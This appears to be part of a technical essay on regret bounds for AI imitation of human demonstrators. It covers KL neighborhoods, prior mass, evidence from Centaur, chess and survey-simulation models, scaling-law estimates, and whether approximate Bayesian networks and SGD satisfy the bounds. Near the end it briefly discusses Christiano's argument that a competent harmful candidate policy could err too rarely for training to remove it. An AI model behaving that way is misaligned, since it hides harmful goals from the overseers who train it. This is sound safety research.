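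Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) prove in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* that, under certain conditions, the expected excess loss is at least the expected description length of the trained weights. They measure description length using the distribution of weights that training would produce if the training labels were redrawn. This distribution depends on the source being imitated, so an imitator couldn't use it as a prior before watching the demonstrator. If the inputs fully determined the labels, a training procedure without randomness would always produce the same network, and the distribution would give that network a probability of 1, however complex it was.

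The theorem also needs a condition that Yang and colleagues can't check directly. The condition fails when a network fits its training data poorly, as in three of their 99 runs on CIFAR-100, a set of small labeled images. The excess was negative in those three runs. In 540 networks trained on the similar CIFAR-10, the excess correlated at 0.92 with the gap between training and test performance. The excess is therefore a good indicator of overfitting, but it doesn't show how much mass random initialization puts near a network.

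### Comparing the measurements

The table converts each result to nats per weight, and to nats per token for a model trained on 20 tokens per weight. The learning coefficient row uses $\lambda \ln n$ with $\lambda = 500$.

| Measurement | Networks | Nats per weight | Nats per token | Limit on the prior mass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local volume | Pythia 31M | 27 | 1.3 | Lower limit, under random initialization |
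| Local learning coefficient | Pythia 6.9B | 0.000002 | 0.0000001 | None |
| 4-bit rounding | Pythia models | 2.8 | 0.14 | Lower limit, under the code's prior |
| Requential code | Language models trained on 20 tokens per weight | About 0.7 | About 0.035 | Lower limit, under the code's prior |
| Summed excess loss | Pythia fit at a billion weights | 13 | 0.66 | None |

None of these measurements gives an upper limit on the mass, so the neighborhoods could have much more mass than the table suggests, and the regret could be much lower.

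When imitating a person, the choice of prior affects how large the network can be. The earlier goal of 0.1 nats per word over a lifetime of speech left about 46 million nats for finding the neighborhood. That is enough for a network with 1.7 million weights at 27 nats per weight, or 66 million weights at 1 bit per weight, although smaller models tend to need more bits per weight.

### From the trained network to the demonstrator

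A large prior mass around a trained network doesn't make the error bound small if the network imitates the demonstrator poorly. For a model with a billion weights and a requential code of 1 bit per weight, the code length adds about 0.7 billion nats to the bound. If the network diverges from the demonstrator by 0.1 nats per token, the mismatch over 20 billion observed tokens adds another 2 billion nats, which a shorter code can't reduce.

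Policies near the network can also be much further from the demonstrator than the network is, because KL divergence doesn't satisfy the triangle inequality. Suppose the demonstrator uses a word 1% of the time, but the network gives it a probability of only $10^{-6}$. The network's divergence from the demonstrator is about 0.08 nats per word. A second policy that gives the word a probability of $10^{-12}$ diverges from the network by only 0.000013 nats per word, because the network hardly ever uses the word. But the second policy's divergence from the demonstrator is 0.22 nats per word.

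Scherlis and Belrose measure divergence from the trained network, so their region can include policies like this one. A region defined by excess loss on the demonstrator's actions would exclude them, since the second policy's loss is 0.14 nats per word higher than the network's. Even that region's distance from the demonstrator would depend on how closely the network matches human behavior.

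## How close do trained networks come to human behavior?

Nobody can directly measure how far a trained network diverges from a human demonstrator, because the network's log loss also includes the human's unpredictability. For web text, a recent fit estimates the divergence at about 0.016 nats per byte, or about 0.07 nats per token, but the same data are consistent with anything from 0 to 0.3 nats per token. Over 1,000 tokens, the central estimate adds up to about 66 nats, so the bound guarantees almost nothing about a rollout of that length.

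### Why log loss doesn't reveal the divergence

A network's average log loss per step has two parts:

$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[-\ln \pi(a \mid h)\big]}_{\text{measured log loss}} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[-\ln \pi^d(a \mid h)\big]}_{\text{demonstrator's entropy}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\left[\ln \frac{\pi^d(a \mid h)}{\pi(a \mid h)}\right]}_{\varepsilon}.$$

We can measure only the left side. A person takes one action after each history, and a long history never comes up again, so we can't tell from the record what else the person might have done.

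Suppose a network's log loss is 0.44 nats per choice. The demonstrator might choose at random with exactly the network's probabilities, in which case $\varepsilon = 0$. Or the demonstrator might follow a fixed list of actions, one for every possible history, each drawn once in advance from those same probabilities. The second demonstrator is deterministic, so $\varepsilon = 0.44$. Both produce any given record with the same probability, so no test on one record can tell them apart.

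Good calibration doesn't show that a network is close to the demonstrator either. Suppose a demonstrator says yes 90% of the time in the morning and 10% in the afternoon. If half the requests come in the morning, a network that always predicts 50% is perfectly calibrated, but it diverges from the demonstrator by 0.37 nats per answer.

Differences between networks are measurable, because the demonstrator's entropy cancels when one network's expected log loss is subtracted from another's. If the difference is 0.1 nats, the worse network's $\varepsilon$ is at least 0.1. The difference doesn't show how large the better network's $\varepsilon$ is.

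### What would separate the two parts

Repeated choices would help estimate the entropy of a person's choices. If a person faces the same situation twice and answers independently, the two answers agree with probability $\sum_a \pi^d(a \mid h)^2$. For a yes-or-no question, 82% agreement means the more likely answer has probability 0.9, so the entropy is 0.33 nats. Subtracting this from the network's log loss leaves $\varepsilon$. In practice people remember their first answer or change their minds, so the second answer isn't an independent draw.

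Asking many people the same question is easier, but it measures the population's entropy, not any one person's. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) compares a model's predictions with the distribution of answers in opinion surveys. The average total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities the two distributions give any event, is about 0.061. Pinsker's inequality then implies an average KL divergence of at least $2 \times 0.061^2 \approx 0.007$ nats per answer, ignoring sampling error in the surveys.

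The other option is to assume a form for the loss curve. If log loss approaches a floor in a known way as networks grow, researchers can fit the floor and treat any loss above it as $\varepsilon$.

### Choices in psychology experiments

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, fine-tuned the language model Llama 3.1 70B on 10.7 million choices that 60,092 people made in 160 experiments. The resulting model, Centaur, had an average log loss of 0.44 nats per response on participants left out of the training data, compared with 0.58 for the original Llama and 0.56 for cognitive models designed for particular tasks. Llama's $\varepsilon$ is therefore at least 0.14 nats on these experiments, while Centaur's could be from 0 to 0.44.

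We can put a lower bound on Centaur's $\varepsilon$ in one experiment, the horizon task, where people choose repeatedly between two options with uncertain rewards. The preprint *Centaur* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2024) lists a log loss of 0.403 for Centaur and 0.360 for the cognitive model, so Centaur's $\varepsilon$ is at least about 0.04 nats per choice, ignoring sampling error.

*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026), a critique of Centaur, correctly treats a log loss of zero as perfect prediction of every choice, but zero is the wrong target for imitating anyone whose choices are partly random.

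The preprint also estimates a ceiling on how predictable people are in two experiments designed so that each choice is independent of the others. Centaur beat this ceiling when given a participant's earlier choices, but reached only about half of it when given each choice alone. No network can beat the demonstrator's own entropy on average, so the ceiling must have been too low for a predictor given the history. The standard calculation leaves out the habits that a person's earlier choices reveal, which help predict the later ones.

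Entropy also varies from group to group, so an estimate from one group may be wrong for another. *Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making* compares two datasets of choices between gambles and finds that choices in one were closer to 50–50, perhaps because its online participants decided more erratically.

Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, tested how Centaur behaves when it runs on its own choices. In one task, the better of two options became the worse one after 50 trials. Centaur predicted the recorded choices better than Llama did, but when acting alone it adapted to the switch less well, and in some runs it never switched. The recorded choices came from a simple learning program, so this test doesn't compare Centaur with people. In the horizon task, which used human data, Centaur again predicted choices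 well but didn't reproduce people's tendency to explore more when they have more choices left.

Binz and colleagues had reported human-like behavior in the same task. They compared total reward and a measure of exploration. Total reward averaged 54.1 for Centaur and 52.8 for people. Namazova and colleagues measured how often the better option was chosen at each stage. Two policies can earn similar rewards with different patterns of choice, so the results don't necessarily conflict.

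An imitator can have a small average loss and still fail to switch when a person would, as in the earlier example of a driver who rarely meets a hazard. If a person switches once in 100 choices, an imitator that repeats the last choice with probability 0.99 has an average loss of only 0.056 nats per choice, and most of that comes from the switch.

*Not Even Wrong* (2025) objects that Centaur models behavior without modeling cognition. This objection matters for psychology but not for the regret bound, which depends only on the probabilities of actions.

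### Chess moves

Chess provides far more data on a single kind of decision. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) trained Maia-3 to predict human players' moves from the current board, the previous seven boards and both players' ratings. The move it predicted as most likely matched the human's in 57.1% of 884,049 positions from online games, compared with 52.0% for the previous version, Maia-2.

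A score of 57.1% could be close to perfect if players are very random, or far from it if they aren't. Accuracy gives only a weak lower limit on $\varepsilon$. If another predictor is more accurate by a fraction $s$, then

$$\varepsilon \ge \frac{s^2}{2}.$$

This holds because a network that ranks a less likely action above the demonstrator's most likely one diverges by at least half the squared difference between the two actions' true probabilities. For Maia-2, $s = 0.051$, so the lower bound is 0.0013 nats per move. Its actual divergence could be hundreds of times larger.

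*Matilda* (2026) reports that the largest Maia-3 model matches about 52% of moves by players rated 900–1200 and 61% by players rated 2500–2800. Stronger players may be less random, or the model may fit them better, but we can't tell which from accuracy.

Thousands of players reach the same opening positions, so counting their moves would reveal the population's entropy at those positions. But the test set leaves out the first 10 moves of each game because models can easily memorize them.

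A player's apparent randomness also depends on what the record includes. *Otter* (2026) presents a chess model that matches 47.6% of moves from the position alone and 55.2% when it also sees the game's history and time information. The unpredictability caused by the clock counts as the demonstrator's entropy if the record omits the clock, but counts toward $\varepsilon$ if the record includes it and the network ignores it. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) similarly separates, for language models, entropy that more context can remove from entropy that would remain.

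### One person or a population

The demonstrator is one person in the examples about a lifetime of speech, but for a network trained on web text it is a large population of writers. Such a network can be close to the population as a whole even if it is far from every individual writer.

In principle, a long enough record closes most of this distance. Imagine a perfect predictor of the world's population, which gives each of 8 billion people's policies equal weight and updates on everything a person does. By the exact-weight bound, its regret on any one of them is at most

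$$\ln(8 \times 10^9) \approx 22.8 \text{ nats}$$

over a lifetime. Real networks are not perfect population predictors, and they often see only a short part of a person's history.

Maia-3 takes a player's rating as input, but not the player's identity. Monroe and colleagues cite earlier work that could identify individual players from just a few games, so players must differ in how they play. But *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (2026) finds that fine-tuning Maia-2 on single players improved its average accuracy by only 0.5%. Both results make sense if the differences are small on each move but add up over many moves. If each move supplied 0.05 nats of evidence, 140 moves would supply about 7 nats, enough to pick one player out of 1,000.

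The most direct evidence about named individuals comes from Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*. They interviewed 1,052 U.S. adults for about two hours each, collected survey answers, and asked a language model to answer other questions as each person would. Two weeks later the participants answered the questions again. The revised study uses Claude Opus 5.5, a 2026 model.

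| Predictor of a person's survey answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The sample's most common answer | 59.3% |
| Simulation from demographics | 60.4% |
| Simulation from interview and surveys | 72.8% |
| Smaller model fine-tuned on other participants' answers | 75.2% |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% |

The simulation based on demographics was only slightly better than guessing the most common answer, so it was in effect predicting how the population answers. The interviews and surveys made the predictions much more specific to the person.

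A perfect imitator that always gave the likeliest answer would be at least as accurate as the retest figure, because a person's second answer is partly random. If every question were yes-or-no and the two answers were independent, 79.5% agreement would put that imitator's accuracy between 79.5% and 88%. The best simulation from interviews and surveys would then fall at least 6.7 percentage points short of that imitator. Assuming the simulation gives its own likeliest answer, its $\varepsilon$ is at least 0.002 nats per answer, twice the radius of 0.001 used in many of the earlier examples.

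The same assumptions would put people's average entropy between 0.28 and 0.36 nats per answer. The log loss of the simulations would then determine $\varepsilon$ to within 0.08 nats. Park and colleagues collected stated probabilities for 200 participants, but they describe scoring those probabilities with the Brier score, a measure of squared error.

The simulations were worse at predicting choices in economic games with real money. On a scale from 0 to 1, their average error was 0.29 when given interviews and surveys, compared with 0.28 for always predicting the sample average and 0.21 for the participants' own second attempts. Knowing more about someone's opinions apparently didn't help predict how they would act when money was at stake.

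### Scaling laws for human text

For text, researchers estimate $\varepsilon$ by fitting a curve to the way loss falls as networks grow. A well-known early fit, from 2022, implied that the loss of DeepMind's language model Chinchilla was roughly 0.25 nats per token above the fitted floor.

Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, provide a more recent fit. They measured 77 public models and 98 small character-level models on web text from August 2026, which most of the models can't have seen in training. They fitted

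$$L(N) = E + A\left(\frac{N}{10^9}\right)^{-\eta},$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $E$ is the floor. Their floor is 0.317 nats per byte, with a plausible range of 0.260 to 0.334. The best model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base, had a loss of 0.334, so its gap is about 0.016 nats per byte and could be anywhere from 0 to 0.074.

The table assumes four bytes per token, which is typical of English.

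| Estimate | Nats per token | Total over 1,000 tokens | Tokens until the total reaches 1 nat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla fit, 2022 | 0.25 | 250 | 4 |
| 2026 fit, central floor | 0.066 | 66 | 15 |
| 2026 fit, lowest floor | 0.29 | 294 | 3 |
| 2026 fit, highest floor | 0 | 0 | Never |

At 250 nats, or even 66, the upper limit on the probability of an event the demonstrator never causes is practically 100%. The two fits used different text and tokens, so the fall from 0.25 to 0.066 is only a rough guide to progress.

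The estimate of the floor is the weak point of this method. If every network in the fit makes some error that never shrinks with size, the fitted floor includes that error and the gap comes out too small. *Repeated Sequences Reveal Gaps between Large Language Models and Natural Language* (2026) notes that estimates of the entropy of language also converge extremely slowly as the context grows. *Scaling limit of the Random Language Model* (2026) extrapolates losses for several models on the same collection of web text and gets limits from 0.71 to 0.84 bits per character. The text has only one entropy, yet these limits differ by up to about 0.36 nats per token, which is more than the whole Chinchilla gap.

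Short contexts are easier because the same few words recur many times. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) finds that different kinds of network approach the same loss at short context lengths as training data increase. This suggests that their loss is close to the true entropy at those lengths, but it is little evidence of how close they come with a 1,000-word history.

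Ravanbakhsh and colleagues can also measure part of the gap without fitting a floor. They combine the predictions of several networks and measure how far the combined loss falls below the networks' average loss. The combined loss can't be lower than the entropy, so this improvement is a lower limit on the networks' average $\varepsilon$. The method misses errors that all the networks share. The improvement shrinks as the networks get larger, but more slowly than the estimated remainder does.

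Growing the networks would reduce $\varepsilon$ slowly if the fitted law continued to hold. The exponent $\eta$ is between 0.19 and 0.31 for the public model families, so making the gap ten times smaller would take between about 1,600 and 170,000 times as many parameters. Shrinking it from 0.066 nats per token to $10^{-5}$, the radius in the earlier rollout example, would take more than a trillion times as many, even with the largest exponent. Better data or architectures might reach that radius with fewer parameters, since the law describes growth within a family.

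The strongest models may already be closer to human behavior than the public ones. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's pretraining loss over time, after OpenAI published its own. Both curves fall, which puts a lower limit on how far the older models diverge from the text each company used, but the curves give no such limit for the newest models.

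These losses also describe networks before reinforcement learning, the later training stage that turns them into assistants. That stage rewards behavior other than matching human text, so it can move a network away from the human demonstrator. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) reports such a shift, using 25.9 million responses from 208,021 participants in psychology experiments. The $\varepsilon$ of a released assistant may therefore be larger than its pretraining loss suggests.

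## Does the bound hold for networks that only approximate Bayesian prediction?

A network that approximates the Bayes mixture satisfies the neighborhood bound only with an extra term. That term can be tiny on average over demonstrators and still be enormous for one of them. Write $\rho$ for the network's predictions. The network's regret is the mixture's regret plus whatever log loss the network adds on the demonstrator's own histories, so

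$$R_n(\rho) \;\le\; n\varepsilon - \ln w(B_\varepsilon) + \mathbb{E}_{\pi^d}\left[\ln\frac{\xi(a_{1:n})}{\rho(a_{1:n})}\right].$$

Training limits a different average. If each training sequence comes from a policy picked at random according to the prior, the network's excess training loss per sequence is

$$\eta = \mathrm{KL}(\xi \,\|\, \rho) = \mathbb{E}_{\xi}\left[\ln\frac{\xi(a_{1:n})}{\rho(a_{1:n})}\right].$$

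The two averages cover different sequences, and a typical training sequence may look nothing like the demonstrator's.

### The penalty for one demonstrator

Li and Teng prove that a network within $\eta$ of the mixture has a regret of at most

$$R_n(\rho) \;\le\; \frac{e}{e-1}\left(\ln\frac{1}{w(\pi^d)} + \frac{\eta}{w(\pi^d)}\right),$$

where $e/(e-1)$ is about 1.58. They study plain sequence prediction, but the result carries over to imitation if the environment is the same in training and testing, because its probabilities cancel as before.

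The proof tags each training sequence with probability equal to the demonstrator's posterior weight at the end of that sequence. A share $w(\pi^d)$ of the sequences gets the tag, and the tagged sequences have exactly the same distribution as the demonstrator's own. By the chain rule, $\eta$ is at least $w(\pi^d)$ times the divergence on tagged sequences, so that divergence is at most $\eta/w(\pi^d)$. This bound compares the demonstrator only with the network's sequences that would also get the tag. Extending the comparison to all the network's sequences adds the logarithmic term and the factor of 1.58.

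For the travel agent with 531,441 candidate policies, the exact mixture's bound was 13.2 nats. A network with an excess loss of $\eta = 0.01$ nats over the whole run has a bound of about 8,400 nats. To keep $\eta/w(\pi^d)$ below 13.2, $\eta$ would have to be below 0.000025 nats. At Christiano's weight of $2^{-10^{14}}$ for a human, no achievable $\eta$ would be small enough.

### Why the penalty can be real

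Regret can equal the bound. Suppose there are $2^{20}$ equally likely demonstrators, about a million, who answer yes or no deterministically. Each gives a different sequence of first 20 answers, so those answers identify the demonstrator, and the mixture then predicts every later answer with certainty. Its regret is $20 \ln 2 \approx 13.9$ nats.

Now take a network that copies the mixture except in one situation. After the 20 answers that identify one particular demonstrator, it predicts 50–50 for the next 1,512 answers. Only one training sequence in a million reaches this situation, so the change adds just

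$$1{,}512 \times \ln 2 \times 2^{-20} \approx 0.001 \text{ nats}$$

to the average training loss. But that demonstrator always reaches it, and the network then loses an extra 1,048 nats. Li and Teng's upper limit for this case is about 1,680 nats, and the actual total is 1,062.

Li and Teng call this the rare-prefix construction and use it to show that the term $\eta/w(\pi^d)$ is unavoidable up to a constant factor. Under a prior that halves with each extra bit of program length, for infinitely many demonstrators some network within $\eta$ of the mixture has an extra squared error of order $\eta\, 2^K$, where $K$ is the length of the demonstrator's shortest program.

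### Averages over demonstrators and shifted priors

If the demonstrator is drawn at random from the prior, the penalty nearly disappears on average. Li and Teng show that the network's average regret over such demonstrators exceeds the mixture's by exactly $\eta$. In the example, one demonstrator in a million has an extra loss of 1,048 nats and the rest have none, which averages to about 0.001 nats. A network with this failure could therefore get an excellent score on a benchmark that averages over many tasks.

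The same is true for squared error, with an excess of at most $\eta$, but not for squared Hellinger distance. Suppose three quarters of demonstrators always say yes and the rest always say no. The mixture's first prediction is 75% yes, but a prediction of 90% yes gives the lowest average squared Hellinger error. Because the mixture does not minimize this error, small departures from it can add error of order $\sqrt{\eta}$, which is much larger than $\eta$ when $\eta$ is small.

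Between one demonstrator and the whole prior, there are cases where the demonstrators at test time come from a different prior $w'$. Suppose $w'(\pi) \le C\,w(\pi)$ for every policy, and let $\xi'$ be the mixture built from $w'$. Li and Teng prove that the network's average regret under $w'$ exceeds that of $\xi'$ by at most

$$\frac{e}{e-1}\left(\ln C + C\eta\right).$$

If $w'$ puts all its mass on one demonstrator, then $C = 1/w(\pi^d)$ and we recover the earlier bound. If $w'$ covers a family of demonstrators who supply 1% of the training sequences, then $C = 100$, and with $\eta = 0.01$ the excess is at most 8.9 nats.

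A designer can lower this limit by training on more data from the family. If the family supplied 20% of the sequences and the network reached the same $\eta$, the limit would fall to 2.6 nats. The original mix of demonstrators would supply the other 80%, and its limit would be 0.4 nats. Li and Teng use this to explain why replaying old training data during fine-tuning can prevent a network from losing its earlier abilities.

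They also suggest changing the training objective. If the designer can label the families during training, the network can be trained to minimize its largest excess loss on any family, so the penalty is no longer divided by the family's share. Without labels, the network can be trained to minimize the average squared log loss. If $\eta$ is now the excess in that average, the penalty grows like $\sqrt{\eta/w(\pi^d)}$ instead of $\eta/w(\pi^d)$, but the bound gains a term that grows like $\ln n$.

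All of these bounds take $\eta$ as given. Li and Teng show that the expected $\eta$ can be infinite with finite training data, because a learner may rule out an event that happened not to occur in its data. Their guarantees still hold for squared error, which stays finite when a prediction is wrong.

### From one demonstrator to a neighborhood

Since a neighborhood can have far more prior mass than the exact demonstrator, it is natural to put $w(B)$ in place of $w(\pi^d)$ here too. Treat the whole neighborhood as one candidate, $\xi_B$, the mixture over $B$ with the prior renormalized. The full mixture gives every sequence at least $w(B)$ times the probability that $\xi_B$ does, so Li and Teng's inequality applies:

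$$\mathrm{KL}(\xi_B \,\|\, \rho) \;\le\; \frac{e}{e-1}\left(\ln\frac{1}{w(B)} + \frac{\eta}{w(B)}\right).$$

They state a version of this for any family of tasks. It limits the network's error on sequences from $\xi_B$, but the demonstrator's sequences come from $\pi^d$. The neighborhood guarantees that $\mathrm{KL}(\pi^d \,\|\, \xi_B)$ is at most $n\varepsilon$, but we can't bound the network's error on the demonstrator's sequences by adding the two divergences, because KL divergence has no triangle inequality, as an earlier example showed.

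The demonstrator's divergence from the network can be far larger than the sum. Suppose a demonstrator recites a certain 1,000-word speech in 1% of sequences. The neighborhood's mixture gives the speech a probability of one in a million, and the network gives it $e^{-10{,}000}$, which is a log loss of 10 nats per word. The demonstrator's divergence from the mixture is about 0.08 nats, and the mixture's divergence from the network is about 0.01 nats. These add up to about 0.09 nats, but the demonstrator's divergence from the network is about 100 nats.

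A stricter kind of closeness does give a bound. Li and Teng don't state it, but it follows from their inequality. Let $A$ again be the set of policies whose log ratio from the demonstrator never exceeds $\varepsilon$ on any step. Using the earlier factor $w(A)\,e^{-n\varepsilon}$ as the weight gives

$$R_n(\rho) \;\le\; \frac{e}{e-1}\left(n\varepsilon - \ln w(A) + \frac{\eta\, e^{n\varepsilon}}{w(A)}\right).$$

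The approximation term now grows exponentially with the number of steps. With $w(A) = 0.01$, $\eta = 0.001$ and $\varepsilon = 0.001$ nats per word, the bound is 9.3 nats over 1,000 words and about 3,500 nats over 10,000 words.

Even without this factor, a neighborhood helps much less here than it did for the exact mixture. The earlier goal of 0.1 nats per word over a lifetime of speech required a prior mass of about $2^{-67{,}000{,}000}$. The exact mixture's bound uses the negative logarithm of this mass, an acceptable 46 million nats, but the bound here divides $\eta$ by the mass itself, which makes it useless. These guarantees are meaningful only when policies like the demonstrator's supply a noticeable share of the training data.

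### A pretrained network as the prior

Pretraining on text from many people can put such a share of the prior near the demonstrator. A pretrained language model has fixed weights, yet its predictions adapt to the text in its context window, an ability called in-context learning. The Bayesian explanation is that the network approximates a mixture over the sources of its training text. Given a passage by one writer, this mixture gives more weight to sources that would probably have produced it. In this explanation, the network's fixed weights correspond to the prior and the passage corresponds to the observed steps.

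The earlier predictor that gave equal weight to 8 billion people had a regret of at most 22.8 nats on any one of them. An approximate version would need $\eta$ to be below $3 \times 10^{-9}$ nats over a whole lifetime to keep $\eta/w(\pi^d)$ below 22.8 nats.

Real networks are far less exact than that. In *Learning Source Structure*, Feder and Urbanke (2026) trained transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, on artificial sequences for which they could compute the exact mixture. Each sequence came from a source with newly drawn parameters. Their largest models came within 0.01 bits per token of the mixture. A gap of 0.005 bits per token adds up to 3.5 nats over 1,024 tokens. For a family that supplied 1% of the training sequences, Li and Teng's limit would then be about 570 nats, compared with about 4,260 for guessing uniformly among 64 symbols.

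The networks did much better than such limits suggest, even on sources outside their training class. In one test, each symbol stood for a pair of values, and in training the two values followed independent random processes. Feder and Urbanke then shuffled the symbols' labels so that no source in the class could match the data. After 1,024 tokens, the exact mixture's regret on the next token was 2.299 bits and a two-layer transformer's was 2.309, so the network matched the mixture closely even where the mixture predicted poorly. After 32 tokens the gap between them was larger, at 0.209 bits, but four-layer networks cut it to 0.062.

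Small networks missed structure that they had to infer from each sequence. When the pairing of symbols changed from sequence to sequence, two-layer networks had a regret of about 0.14 bits after 1,024 tokens, close to the 0.124 bits of a Bayesian predictor that ignores the pairing. The full mixture had a regret of 0.038 bits, and eight-layer networks with more training reached 0.040. A person's habits may also have structure that only a large enough network would pick up.

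These sources have at most 64 symbols and the networks have at most 26 million parameters, so the results don't give a value of $\eta$ for human text. Feder and Urbanke also caution that matching the mixture's loss doesn't show that a network computes a posterior.

*In-context learning* theory suggests how the gap between a network's predictions and exact Bayesian prediction might shrink with scale. *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) bounds this gap for a simplified transformer by two terms, one for the network's limited capacity and one for limited pretraining. Extra capacity lowers the first term but raises the second unless the training data grow too. The proof assumes that the order of the examples in the context doesn't matter, which is false for a person's speech.

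### Which prior does pretraining produce?

A network's learned prior may cover only the sources in its training data, or it may extend to new ones. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, trained transformers on a fixed number of tasks, such as predicting draws from urns with different proportions of colored balls. They compared each network with two Bayesian predictors, one with a prior over only the urns in the training set and one with a continuous prior over all possible urns.

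Networks trained on few urns behaved as if their prior covered only those urns, and networks trained on many behaved as if they had the continuous prior. At intermediate numbers, a network first behaved as if it had the continuous prior and then, with more training, moved to the prior on the training urns. Wurgaft and colleagues explain this as a trade-off between loss and complexity. Memorizing the training urns gives a lower loss but is more complex, so networks do it only after enough training.

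In imitation, more pretraining could therefore reduce the prior mass near a new person. The mismatch would then add up with every step, as it did for the imitator whose prior included only three possible probabilities.

There is also evidence that language models are not Bayesian in context. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested a property that holds for any Bayesian predictor that treats the order of the data as irrelevant. Suppose such a predictor gives "yes" a probability of 60%. If we draw the next answer from its own prediction, add it to the record and ask again, the new probability must average 60% across the possible draws. In the experiments, language models violated this property, and their uncertainty didn't fall with more data in the way Bayesian learning predicts.

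This rules out a mixture over sources whose draws are independent. It is weaker evidence against a mixture over human writing, where order matters and repetition often changes what comes next, so even an exact mixture could fail the same test. But the violations show that one can't assume a language model will behave like the right mixture on simple data.

### Early demonstrations

Before anyone relies on an imitator, it can also improve its prior by watching the demonstrator. Cohen and colleagues suggest starting with $N$ demonstrations in a row and treating the resulting posterior as the new prior. If half the weight is on candidates that confidently expect a different action, seeing the demonstrator's action nearly doubles the weight on the truth. In one run of their travel agent simulation, the truth's weight had risen from 1/531,441 to at least 0.2 by step 1,000.

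Their worst case resembles the earlier example of 1,000 candidates in which each false one errs at a different step. In that example, 100 demonstrations rule out only 100 candidates, so the weight on the true candidate rises from about 1/1,000 to 1/900.

The total bound on the mixture's cumulative regret stays the same, because the imitator has already incurred the extra loss that raised the weight. Bounds that depend on $1/w(\pi^d)$, such as the bound on the number of queries, improve more.

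Cohen dismissed Christiano's example by relying on the truth's weight growing quickly early on, but that growth may slow once the remaining rivals all predict ordinary behavior correctly. Christiano argued that a competent harmful candidate would err less than once in any feasible amount of training. If so, early demonstrations wouldn't remove it.

A demonstrator outside the class has no weight that could rise. The posterior mass of its neighborhood can rise or fall. In the earlier fair-coin example, the group that included the nearly fair coins fell from half of the prior to 4% of the posterior after 1,000 answers.

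Early demonstrations don't remove Li and Teng's penalty either. In the rare-prefix example, 20 answers raise the demonstrator's posterior weight to 1, and the network makes its 1,512 bad predictions after that. $\eta$ limits the network's distance from the mixture only on average over all openings, and after one rare opening the distance can be a million times larger. To benefit from the new prior, a designer would have to train or test the network on continuations of the demonstrator's own record.

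### Does gradient descent sample from the posterior?

So far, this section has treated the trained network as a whole mixture. A network can also be treated as a single candidate, with a prior over weights from which gradient descent picks one setting. A commenter on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* objected that Cohen's argument treats the imitator as a perfect Bayesian when in practice it is just a trained network. The commenter withdrew the objection after another reader explained that Bayesian updating represents the training process. The evidence on whether training resembles Bayesian updating is mixed.

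In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020), Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues trained between 10,000 and a million networks per experiment with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which updates the weights using small batches of data. They compared how often the networks produced each labeling of a test set with that labeling's posterior probability under random weights. The two correlated strongly across several architectures and datasets. Batch size and training algorithm caused smaller differences.

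The experiments covered yes-or-no classification with no errors on the training data, and they estimated the posterior probabilities with an approximation that is exact only for infinitely wide networks. A more direct test is to draw random weights until a network fits all the training data. Peleg and Hein (2024) did this with small training sets in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*. Making the networks wider improved those trained with SGD but barely changed the randomly drawn ones, so SGD must add a bias of its own.

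In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) note that Peleg and Hein used at most 32 training examples, and that E. Yang and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion with larger datasets. To cover the dataset sizes in between, they used a method from statistical physics that moves randomly through weight space while favoring accuracy levels it has rarely visited. They calculated how many weight settings have each level of accuracy from the corrections needed to visit all levels equally often. Their networks had about 76,000 to 152,000 weights, each either $+1$ or $-1$, and classified small images of digits (MNIST) or clothing (Fashion-MNIST). The table gives test accuracy for their base model.

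| Training examples | MNIST, random draw | MNIST, gradient descent | Fashion-MNIST, random draw | Fashion-MNIST, gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 31.7% | 58.8% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 62.1% | 76.5% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 67.3% | 76.4% |

The advantage of gradient descent generally shrank as the data grew, though for a deeper network on MNIST it rose from 8.3 to 12.6 percentage points between 300 and 600 examples. At 600 examples it was between 5 and 14 points for all the models. Given this trend, the difference could plausibly become small with enough data, but 600 images are very far from the data a language model is trained on.

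Theory also suggests that SGD approximates a modified posterior rather than the exact one. *Almost Bayesian* (Hennick and De Baerdemacker, 2025) models the late stage of SGD as diffusion through a porous material, where some regions are hard to reach. Under its assumptions, which include large batches, the long-run distribution within a region follows the likelihood raised to a power. This resembles the tempered posteriors discussed earlier, which concentrate near the demonstrator under weaker conditions than the exact posterior does. But the power depends on the local learning coefficient, so it can differ between regions, whereas Zhang's guarantee needs a single power below 1.

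Scherlis and Belrose think that training real networks probably doesn't sample from the Bayesian posterior. A version of gradient descent with added noise would do so in principle, but only after an unrealistically long time. Ordinary SGD has the further problem that its distribution over weights isn't Bayesian at small scales.

Sampling perfectly from the posterior would still not guarantee the neighborhood bound, because a single sampled network's regret is the mixture's regret plus the mixability gap. In the example of the scripts, that gap was infinite. Pakman and colleagues' comparison concerns such single draws, so it doesn't show whether gradient descent predicts better or worse than the mixture. Averaging the predictions of several independent draws would reduce the gap, but it would require training and running several networks.
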